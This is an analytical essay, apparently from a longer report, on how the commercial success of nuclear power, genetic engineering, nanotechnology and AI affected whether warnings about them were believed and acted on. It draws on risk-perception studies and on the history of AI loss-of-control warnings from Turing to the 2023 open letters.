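# How commercial track records shaped whether warnings about technologies were heeded

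## What it means for a warning to be heeded and for a technology to pay

People have warned of grave dangers from nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence. Some of these warnings came before the technology had earned any money, and others came when there was already an industry. The question is whether governments, companies and scientists acted on such warnings more readily or less readily as the technology proved profitable.

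Commercial success could make warnings about a technology either more or less likely to be heeded. Sales might make a warning more believable, because a product that sells usually works, and few people worry about a machine that doesn't. But sales also create shareholders, suppliers and satisfied customers who stand to lose if the warning is heeded. The prospect of profit can have an effect even before anyone has made money, because investors and officials act on forecasts. Whether commercial success helps or hinders warnings matters to anyone deciding when to write safety rules. They face the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its harms, and by the time people do, it is hard to change.

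### Degrees of heeding

A warning is a public or internal statement, with reasons, that a technology may cause serious harm. To heed it is to act on it, which people can do to very different degrees. Five steps cover most of the range:

1. Someone with the power to act notices the warning. A hearing, a board minute or a reply in print is enough to show this.
2. That person believes it, whether or not they say so in public.
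3. Developers restrain themselves voluntarily. A moratorium, meaning a pause on a kind of work, belongs here when the people doing the work agree to it among themselves.
4. A legislature, a regulator or a funder writes a binding rule.
5. Somebody changes the design because of the warning, or halts the work.

The steps can happen out of order. A legislature can pass a law because voters are worried, even though its own members think the danger is remote.

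Responses to warnings also differ in how long they last. Scientists may pause their work for a few months; a law may stand for fifty years, or a later government may repeal it after two. The reason a response ends also matters. A company that drops a precaution because a competitor never adopted it has stopped taking the warning seriously, unlike researchers who drop the same precaution because experiments showed the danger to be small.

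Researchers who study other kinds of warning divide responses into similar stages. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on disaster alerts, describes people understanding an alert, believing it, applying it to themselves, deciding what to do, and looking for confirmation, almost always with a delay before they act. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask why foreign ministries largely accept some warnings of war and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Warnings about technology are harder to get acted on than disaster alerts because the people who receive them may not be the people in danger. Someone who hears a flood siren may drown, but the director of a chemical company who reads a warning about its product may live far from the plant, and so has much less reason to act even after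 believing the warning.

In practice, there seems to be a large gap between believing a warning and acting on it. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected histories of hazards on which authorities acted late. The agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes its conclusion from the first set, that "the absence of political will" in the face of conflicting costs and benefits seemed to matter even more than a shortage of trusted information.

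Suppose a firm makes batteries for electric bicycles. An engineer there sends the directors a memo warning, with test results, that a few cells in every million will catch fire if they charge in a hot room. The directors order new tests, agree that the engineer is right and set aside $3 million for claims. But they go on selling the same battery, because a safer cell would not fit the $40 million production line they bought last year. The warning has reached only the second step. Someone who looked only at the battery would conclude that nobody had believed the engineer, and might call for better evidence, which the directors already have. If the memo had arrived before the firm ordered the line, a safer cell would have needed only some extra design work.

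### What counts as paying

A technology's commercial track record is what it has earned so far. Sales are a better measure of this than profit, since a company can win customers for years while losing money on each of them. Three other things are easy to confuse with it. Promised returns are earnings that backers forecast but the technology has not yet produced. Sunk capital is money already spent on plants, products or research, which the owners would lose if they had to stop or redesign. Technical ability means that the technology has been shown to work, which may happen long before anybody buys it.

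*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) shows that American nuclear power in the mid-1950s had technical success, promised returns, investment and earnings in very unequal amounts. Test reactors belonging to the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of the field, had already shown that fission could produce electricity. The agency's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said in a 1954 speech that nuclear electricity could be "too cheap to meter", which Walker and Wellock call a flight of fancy that neither the agency nor the industry shared. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants, but most of the money was still to be spent. An American Management Association symposium concluded in 1957 that quick profits were unlikely for a decade. A warning in 1956 therefore came after the technology had been shown to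 work but well before it had proved profitable.

### Four ways money could matter, and one way it might not

The first claim is that commercial success makes warnings about a technology more credible. People who have never seen a technology do anything useful have little reason to think it could do anything terrible, and sales are evidence of its power that doesn't depend on trusting the inventor. If this is right, belief should rise with sales, and warnings from before the first sale should mostly fail at the first or second step. But a laboratory demonstration might also make warnings credible, so the claim is best tested on cases where the technology plainly worked and nobody was buying it yet.

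A different claim is that a technology's benefits may make people more willing to tolerate a danger they already believe is real. Most drivers, for example, know that cars kill people and drive anyway. On this view, once a technology becomes useful to millions, there will be less demand for rules even if nobody's estimate of the risk has changed. This is compatible with the claim about credibility. Commercial success could lead people to believe more warnings but act on fewer of them, in which case whether it helps or hurts has no single answer.

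Even before a technology had sales, the promise of profits could make warnings about it unwelcome. People who need money from investors or the public have reason to keep talk of catastrophe away from them, especially when forecast profits are large and nothing has yet been sold. In 1955, when the nuclear power industry had sold nothing, Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", as Walker and Wellock record. Libby was a public official speaking of a benefit to mankind, so the motive need not be private gain. In the case of AI, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, expected that commercial incentives would tempt corporations to loosen controls to get ahead of rivals.

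Finally, sunk capital may block action, as it did for the battery makers, even though an economist would object that money already spent should not affect a decision. An existing plant can keep earning at low running cost, whereas a redesigned one needs new money, and managers also dislike admitting to a write-off. Resistance should therefore grow with the amount invested, even where the investment has disappointed commercially. It should also be selective, with owners accepting training courses and paperwork but fighting anything that means rebuilding.

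The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that vested interests strongly oppose the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before they have full proof of harm, because these interests see short-term economic costs in it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether a company that complains of cost is defending sunk capital or promised profits. Only cases with a great deal of one and little of the other can separate the two.

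All four claims could be irrelevant if accidents are what move people. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the American debate on reactor safety moved "from the hypothetical to reality" with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In a talk reported by MIT News, Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, described "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of discounting a disaster because it has never happened. It is also among the 24 factors that Clarke and R. P. Eddy use to identify warnings at risk of neglect, according to a review of their book *Warnings* from NDU Press (2017). Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, see incidents having the same influence on AI policy, where well-publicised cases such as discriminatory algorithms in British visa decisions led to changes.

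This explanation is serious but hard to test, because an industry that sells more also runs more machines and so has more accidents. Since revenue and accidents rise together, either could be the reason for a new law. The useful cases are those in which people acted without a prior accident, and they show that accidents cannot be the whole explanation. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1974, Congress decided to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission after years of attacks on its regulation, more than four years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

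### The dates

| Technology | First prominent warning | First commercial sale | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (United States) | 1954: a General Electric manager tells Congress that accidents are possible | 1957: electricity from the first civilian reactors | 1946: Congress bars private use; 1954: Congress allows it and orders safety rules |
| Genetic engineering | 1973: biologists' letter in *Science* | 1982: human insulin from bacteria | 1976: US National Institutes of Health guidelines, binding on researchers it funds |
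| Nanotechnology | 1986: Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* | 1990s: nanoparticles in sunscreen; none for Drexler's molecular manufacturing | 2006: reporting rule in Berkeley, California; none for molecular manufacturing |
| Artificial intelligence | 1960: Norbert Wiener's article in *Science* | 1980s: narrow programs; 2020: paid access to OpenAI's GPT-3, a general model | By 2019: rules on narrow uses, such as California's law that bots must identify themselves; 2023: China's measures on generative AI |

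Several of these dates depend on what one counts. A rule on a technology may not address the danger someone warned about. Drexler warned about molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by placing molecules precisely, but the Berkeley rule dealt with ordinary nanoparticles. Giving only the year can also hide how close together two events were. President Eisenhower signed the 1954 act on August 30 and started the ground-breaking for the Shippingport nuclear plant on September 6 (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985, *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*).

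### How far four cases can go

These four technologies are famous partly because of the warnings, so they are a poor sample. The European Environment Agency's histories are a worse sample still. In all fourteen cases in its first volume, and most of those in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the authorities had a warning and failed to prevent the harm. Studying only disasters that were foreseen makes it look as if people always ignore warnings. Meyer points out in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that research on foreign policy is also tilted towards under-reaction. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer also wonders whether the literature exaggerates how good the ignored warnings were.

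The historical record is also biased towards technologies that made money. If a warning ever stopped a technology before it sold anything, there is no industry history to record the episode, so it will rarely appear on lists of warnings, and the best examples of warnings that succeeded early may have been forgotten.

An unheeded warning may also have been wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a risk that did not exist. They accepted the charge in only four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. But they count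 a case as a false alarm only if a regulator acted. They put mistaken warnings that led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, in a separate category. Their count of four in 88 is therefore evidence about overreaction and can't show how many ignored warnings deserved to be ignored.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University went back to 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. In hindsight, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*. The sample is small and concerns health hazards, but a false-alarm rate of about four in ten is far too high for every neglected warning to count as a failure. Acting on false warnings also does harm, and Mazur lists wasted money, needless fear and regulators' loss of credibility before the next danger arrives.

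Mazur also found that the valid warnings tended to differ from the others from the start. They came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government agents or citizens' groups, while the amount of press excitement made no difference. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, was an exception, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen. This complicates any comparison of early and late warnings. Nobody can measure a technology's harms before it exists, so an early warning usually rests on argument, while a late one can rest on data. If people took the late warnings more seriously, better evidence might explain it just as well as revenue does.

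*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Those works report large differences between the two technologies: AI is software and hard to monitor, it moves faster, and there is no common view of its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. The most important difference here is that private industry leads AI, while the state controlled nuclear technology in its early years. According to Walker and Wellock, even when Congress opened the field to companies in 1954, it was motivated mainly by American leadership and prestige in the Cold War, and only secondarily by the need for electricity. An official who dismissed a warning about reactors in those years may therefore have been thinking about competition with the Soviet Union rather than commercial returns.

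Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison. She finds that scholars use it to borrow concepts, to learn what is likely to fail and to make bold proposals discussable, and that none of this requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right for these modest uses, but forecasting how AI companies will behave requires a closer likeness. Hatz also reports two objections from the historians in her sample, that nuclear weapons are a single case and that history offers no counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the 1970s with a profitable gene-splicing industry already in place to see whether the biologists would still have held back. Using four cases instead of one helps a little, but any two of them differ in decade, funders and the visibility of their dangers, so no pair isolates the effect of money.

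Governments reason from such cases anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which deals with the most capable general AI models, drew lessons from the internet, consumer products and the energy industry, and favoured using early opportunities to make policy. Other precedents might have led to a different conclusion. The cases are also not independent, because the people in the later ones had read about the earlier ones. In 2016, Eden was already citing both nuclear treaties and Asilomar as models for AI, so if AI researchers later behaved like the biologists of 1975, some were deliberately copying them.

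## How commercial success makes a danger believable: AI before 2023

Anyone who warns that a technology will be dangerously powerful claims both that it will work and that it will then do harm. Listeners who reject the first claim have no need to consider the second. Sales are evidence for the first claim, so they can lead people to take seriously a warning that sounded like science fiction a year earlier, even though the person giving it has added nothing new.

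A simple formula captures the reasoning:

credence in danger = P(works) × P(harm if it works)

Credence is degree of belief, from 0 to 1. P(works) is the probability that the technology will do what its builders promise, and P(harm if it works) is the probability of serious harm if it does.

Suppose an official gives a proposed machine a 0.05 chance of working and, if it works, a 0.1 chance of causing a disaster. The official then puts the overall chance of disaster at 0.005, or one in 200, and most officials have more urgent things to do. Then the machine goes on sale and thousands of firms buy it, so the official raises the estimated chance that it works to 0.8. The estimated chance of disaster rises sixteenfold, to 0.08, even though the official has heard no new argument about harm.

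Sales can also reassure the official. If the firms use the machine for years without incident, the official may cut P(harm if it works) to 0.02, which lowers the credence to 0.016, a fifth of its peak but still more than three times its starting value. P(harm if it works) would have to fall below 0.00625 for the official to be less worried than at the start. Uneventful use is good evidence about faults that would show up early and often, but it is poor evidence about a disaster that only a much more capable machine could cause.

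Sales matter most when people start out sceptical that a technology works. If a working prototype has already raised P(works) to 0.7, sales that raise it to 0.8 move credence in the danger only from 0.07 to 0.08. AI is a good case for separating the effect of demonstrations from the effect of revenue, because the two came at different times.

### Warnings from 1951 to 1965

In a 1951 lecture titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing said that machines able to think would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The first commercially sold computers went into use that year to do calculations.

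Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a fuller warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that a machine may act so fast that its owners cannot understand what it is doing in time to stop it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

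Wiener also explained why people had "pooh-poohed" such dangers. They assumed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and concluded that it must always remain under its maker's control. They were doubting P(works), and Wiener answered by pointing to checkers programs that learned from play and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the person who had programmed them.

The demonstration impressed Wiener more than it impressed Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers program. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, a newsletter article about the episode, quotes Samuel's reply that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". The newsletter presents this as a large company pushing back, and IBM did have computers to sell. But Samuel had reasons, which Burck (1964) set out in *Will the computer outwit man?* for readers of the business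 magazine *Fortune*. Samuel expected that in about twenty years businessmen might talk over problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and that machines would design more powerful machines. He thought people would stay in control because they would have to understand each step before they could instruct a machine to take it. He allowed one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

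Samuel therefore gave useful machines a high P(works) and almost no chance of running out of control. He thought dangerous machines had almost no chance of existing, and strong sales of useful ones would not have changed his mind. Sales are often weak evidence about a warning because they show that the product on sale works, while the warning may be about something else.

Computers were already a business by 1964, and Burck used that fact to reassure readers. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that people would hand over moral and social decisions to machines. Burck replied that such warnings were "drawn not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", although he granted that only fools would ignore them. He added that companies owned most computers, and that a company that left its judgments to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter competitors. By this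 argument, commercial use lowers P(harm if it works), as in the example, where it falls to 0.02.

The formula also leaves out harm from machines that work badly, and warnings of such harm are no less believable when the technology disappoints. For example, the psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck's readers that computers were worrying because they did *not* think as people do, and so would make poor social and military decisions.

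I. J. Good's 1965 warning was of the other kind and concerned a machine far beyond any that existed. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers who quote this sentence often leave out the proviso, which is the warning. Good expected some readers to find the idea fanciful. He also opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so a reader who believed every word could take it as a reason to hurry.

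### 1972 and the first slump

In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs it from archives. The group listed specific dangers, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, help for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. But John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought it "too early to speculate", and the group's closing statement committed nobody to further work.

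Michie gave the participants a questionnaire and later sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' summary of the results, *Michie Survey*, about half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Almost nobody expected human-level machines within twenty years.

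So experts didn't need sales to take the danger seriously. AI had earned almost nothing by 1972, yet about half of those who answered saw more than a negligible risk. But they thought the machines were a long way off. McCarthy believed that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but only after fundamental discoveries that nobody had yet made. P(works) therefore needs a date. A researcher might give a probability of 0.9 that such a machine will eventually work but only 0.02 that it will work within ten years, and would then have little reason to restrict research now.

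Powell, less charitably, calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous, and attributes it to threats to the researchers' funding and to their own political views about the future. If she is right about the funding, research grants influenced these academics in the same way that promised profits can influence a company. She is certainly right that they were willing to speculate, since Michie's questionnaire asked them to predict when machines would match adult humans. But a person can honestly name a danger without knowing what to do about it, and it is hard to think of a useful precaution the group could have taken with the programs of 1972.

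A month after the meeting, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill finished a survey of AI for the Science Research Council, a British public funder. The council published it, with replies from Stuart Sutherland and other researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill wrote that researchers had entered the field with high hopes that were "very far from having been realised". Funders had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very few useful results.

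Lighthill compared AI with several technologies from industry. Smith's Aviation had used classical control engineering to build an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots. Another British firm, Image Analysing Computers, had succeeded commercially with conventional programs that read microscope slides. In Lighthill's view, AI had to compete with products like these and was losing. Some scientists had written to him that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he suggested comparing past predictions with performance before believing new ones.

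The Science Research Council had not asked Lighthill about danger, but a reader who accepted his estimate of P(works) had no reason to worry about machines taking over. This is the credibility claim in reverse, since the warnings depended on forecasts that a poor record made hard to believe. The report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in the field for almost a decade. Michie (1973) insisted in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that the subject was "here to stay", but he was defending the field's future, and a researcher doing that has little to gain from dwelling on its dangers.

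### The boom of the 1980s

AI first earned serious money in the 1980s, from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One called XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed. Symbolics, the largest maker, lost more than $25 million that fiscal year on sales of $104 million.

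Revenue alone does not seem to have made warnings about machines escaping human control credible. AI was earning money in the mid-1980s, but the researchers Roger Schank and John McDermott used a 1984 conference panel to warn that business enthusiasm had got out of hand and could lead to disappointment, as it did within three years.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measured how the *New York Times* wrote about AI between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000 that mentioned AI. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked which specific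 hopes and fears from a list it expressed. For each year, Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of all the newspaper's articles that discussed AI and the share of AI articles that expressed each hope or fear.

AI coverage fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s share of AI articles, an increase that growth in coverage can't explain because it is measured as a share. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, just after the market collapsed, and have declined since, apart from a late uptick. Many of the later complaints refer to past failures.

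These trends fit the formula fairly well. Complaints about slow progress are a rough measure of doubt that AI will work, and as they faded, hopes for AI in medicine and fear of losing control both increased. Both should increase if readers and journalists were raising P(works), because a technology's benefits and harms both depend on its working. If people had only become more convinced that a working AI would be harmful, coverage should have become gloomier overall, and it didn't.

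The data on fear are limited, however. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express the fear, although requiring two votes would have missed about four in ten of those that did. These figures come from one newspaper, though they found a similar rise in Reddit comments between 2010 and 2015. Coverage also shows only that people noticed a worry, not that they believed it.

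Fast and Horvitz call the cause of the 2009 rise unclear. It followed advances in neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar where computer scientists debated limits on AI research. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting, so some of the fear in the data may be a response to scientists' organised efforts to discuss such fears. The subject keywords most associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015 include "start-ups" and "doomsday". Commercial interest and fear grew together in those years, but newspaper counts cannot show whether one led to the other.

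### Revenue or demonstrations?

Comparing separate periods works better, because in some of them AI was earning money without surprising anyone, and in others it was the reverse.

| Period | What AI was earning | What AI had visibly done | Concern about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1965 | Very little, though computers sold well | Learned to beat its programmer at checkers | Headlines about Wiener; a few papers |
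| 1985–1988 | Customers spent over $1 billion a year | Applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks | Less than a third of its later share of AI coverage |
| 2009–2015 | Earnings from narrow uses; no general system on sale | Learned to recognise images and speech | Rising coverage; Bostrom's book; an open letter |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI: about $28 million in the previous year | Conversed, wrote and programmed on request | Two public letters, the second signed by heads of AI companies |

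The 1980s are the strongest evidence against the idea that revenue alone made warnings about AI believable. Customers bought many AI systems, but fear of losing control of AI was much rarer than it later became, probably because expert systems did what their programmers had written down. Their sales confirmed Samuel's view that a machine puts out only what people have put in, so they gave people no reason to believe Wiener.

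Concern revived when programs began to learn things their programmers could not have written down. Neural networks made large gains in image recognition in 2012. Two years later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine more capable than people might escape human control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, released an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including leading AI researchers.

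Better arguments may also have helped. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book in *Futures*, found it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on the subject. Readers persuaded by the book would have raised their estimate of P(harm if it works), whatever the state of the technology.

During this revival, investors were mostly betting on future profits. In 2014 Google bought the London company DeepMind for a reported £400 million, although DeepMind had no product on sale. To an outsider, the price may have been as persuasive as a sales figure, because an expert buyer had bet heavily on the technology working. Expected profits can therefore make a danger more believable too, at least when someone has invested money in the technology.

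The letters of 2023 are the best test. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service in November 2022, and by one widely reported estimate it had 100 million users within about two months. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

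According to press reports, OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022 and lost about $540 million. Its revenue was roughly a quarter of Symbolics's in 1987, even before adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's sales were growing fast by the time of the letters, and large technology firms had earned a great deal for years from narrower AI in advertising and search, but neither can have done much to persuade the signatories that general AI was close. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. He had changed his mind about P(works) and its date because of what the systems could do.

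People became more willing to believe warnings about AI once they had evidence of its power that didn't depend on trusting its makers. Sales can provide such evidence, but a free product that millions of people could try for themselves convinced them faster, and it came before the revenue.

In 2023, the prospect of profit could also make AI seem more dangerous to people who already accepted that it would work, because companies in a race have less time for precautions. Microsoft had agreed in January to put billions of dollars more into OpenAI, and rivals were hurrying to release their own products. The March letter described the laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. None of the leading laboratories paused, and before the end of the year OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $1 billion.

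## How benefits change the public's view of risk

People who benefit from a technology may tolerate more danger from it. They may also come to see it as less dangerous, which is a different effect. A commuter who thinks driving is risky but worth it might still support a rule that makes cars safer at little cost, while one who has come to think driving is safe will see no need for the rule.

### Starr's cube law

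In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much danger people will accept for a given benefit. He assumed that society had settled by trial and error on a tolerable balance between risk and benefit for the technologies it had long used. If so, he could infer people's preferences from records of what they did, without asking them.

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he took the benefit to be what the average participant spends. For risks that people can hardly avoid, such as those of electric power, he used what the technology adds to a person's income. He also compared accident rates in mines with miners' wages. From all this he concluded that acceptable risk was "crudely proportional to the third power of the benefits":

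accepted risk ∝ benefit³

Starr estimated that the risk of death people accept from a technology rises with the cube of its benefits. Doubling the benefits would therefore multiply the accepted risk by eight, and a tenfold increase would multiply it by 1,000. He also estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. They started with miners. Most of a miner's wage would be due even in a safe mine, so they subtracted $2 an hour, the average pay for basic services in American coal mining in 1967. The remaining pay rose roughly in line with risk. Suppose one mine pays $2.50 an hour and another, twice as dangerous, pays $3.00. The extra pay for danger doubles from $0.50 to $1.00, as the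 risk does, but the total wage rises by only a fifth. Anyone who compares risk with total wages will therefore think that people accept a much larger risk for a slightly larger benefit.

For the other activities, Otway and Cohen fitted curves to the points on Starr's graph:

| Data | Power of benefit | Effect on accepted risk of doubling the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's conclusion | 3 | 8 times |
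| Miners, after subtracting basic pay | About 1 | 2 times |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times |
| Involuntary risks | About 6 | 64 times |

Otway and Cohen did not propose these exponents as better laws. The sixth power was fitted to three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power), because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural hazards, and had placed it arbitrarily. The fitted lines for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so no single factor such as 1,000 can describe the gap between them.

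Estimates of accepted risk depend heavily on how benefits are valued. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the output of the whole utility sector was only about $100 per person. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference changes the accepted risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the entire gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

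They still thought that benefit and accepted risk were related in some way, and noted that Starr had attached proper caveats to his results. But accident records show how many people died, while people decide based on how much danger they think there is, and better curve-fitting can't remove that limitation. Someone who has never heard of a risk has not accepted it, and warnings are often about risks that people haven't heard of.

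### Thirty activities, rated twice

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, ranging from swimming to nuclear power. One group rated each item's total benefit to society, including jobs and money, and another rated its risk of death. Everyone then judged whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to be. They could also answer that a higher risk would be acceptable.

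Fischhoff's team calculated a technology's acceptable risk by dividing its judged risk by how many times safer participants wanted it to be. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 ÷ 7.9, or 6.3.

In 1978 people accepted more risk from more beneficial activities, but the relation was weak. The correlation was 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so differences in benefit accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in acceptable risk. In the 2013 data the correlations were −0.19 and −0.12, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Both samples were unrepresentative and the second was small, so the change may not reflect a change in the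 public. But the two samples ranked the 30 items in much the same order for risk and for benefit, so new opinions about which items are dangerous or useful are unlikely to explain the difference.

Some items don't fit well with the idea that people accept more risk in exchange for more benefit. In 2013 smoking had the lowest benefit score, 13, and one of the highest risk scores, yet participants wanted little or no reduction in its risk. Nuclear power had a benefit score of 58, well above the average of 42, yet they wanted it to be at least 2.5 times safer. They also rated its risks as the least voluntary, least controllable and most dreaded of the 30 items. Whether people can choose their own exposure seems to matter more than how much society gains. Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks has therefore held up better than his claim that acceptable risk rises with the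 cube of the benefit, although his estimate that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones has not held up.

### Describing the benefits

Neither study found that people generally rated the more beneficial activities as safer. Across the 30 items, judged risk and judged benefit had no significant relation. In 1994, however, Ali Alhakami and Slovic found an inverse relation when comparing different people's judgments of the same technology, and linked it to how each person felt about the technology overall. People who like nuclear power, for example, tend to think it more useful and safer than people who dislike it do.

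Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, proposed that people use their general feeling about a technology as a shortcut for judging both its risks and its benefits. In a first experiment, they put participants under time pressure, and the inverse relation between judged risk and judged benefit became stronger, as expected if hurried people rely more on feeling. In a second, they gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, and judgments of the other changed too.

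*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each person read only one kind of text, describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks.

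People who read that a technology's benefits were high lowered their ratings of its risks by an average of 0.62 points, although the texts contained no information about safety. Those who read that the benefits were low also lowered their risk ratings slightly, by 0.14 points, rather than raising them. Information about risks had a stronger effect on ratings of benefits. People who read that the risks were high lowered their benefit ratings by about one point, and those who read that the risks were low raised them by about three-quarters of a point.

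So benefits can make a danger seem smaller as well as more tolerable. In the formula for credence in danger, good news about what a technology does can lower P(harm if it works) even when the news is no evidence about harm. The failure of the low-benefit texts suggests that disappointment with a product does not simply reverse this effect, so poor sales may not make the public more afraid of it. The larger effect of risk on judged benefit gives a company a commercial reason to dislike warnings, since customers who hear that its product is dangerous may also think it less useful.

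These shifts are modest, and the participants rated each technology minutes after reading a paragraph about it. The experiment did not change how much anyone actually benefited from nuclear power. Efendic and his colleagues also caution that neither they nor the original experimenters showed that feelings cause the effect. People may instead reason, for example, that a technology with great benefits would not be in wide use if it were very dangerous.

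### More people use AI, and they are no less worried

The growing use of AI allows a test of whether personal benefit reduces fear of a technology. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 49% of Americans used chatbots at least occasionally in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*). If personal benefit reduced fear, worry about AI should have fallen over those two years.

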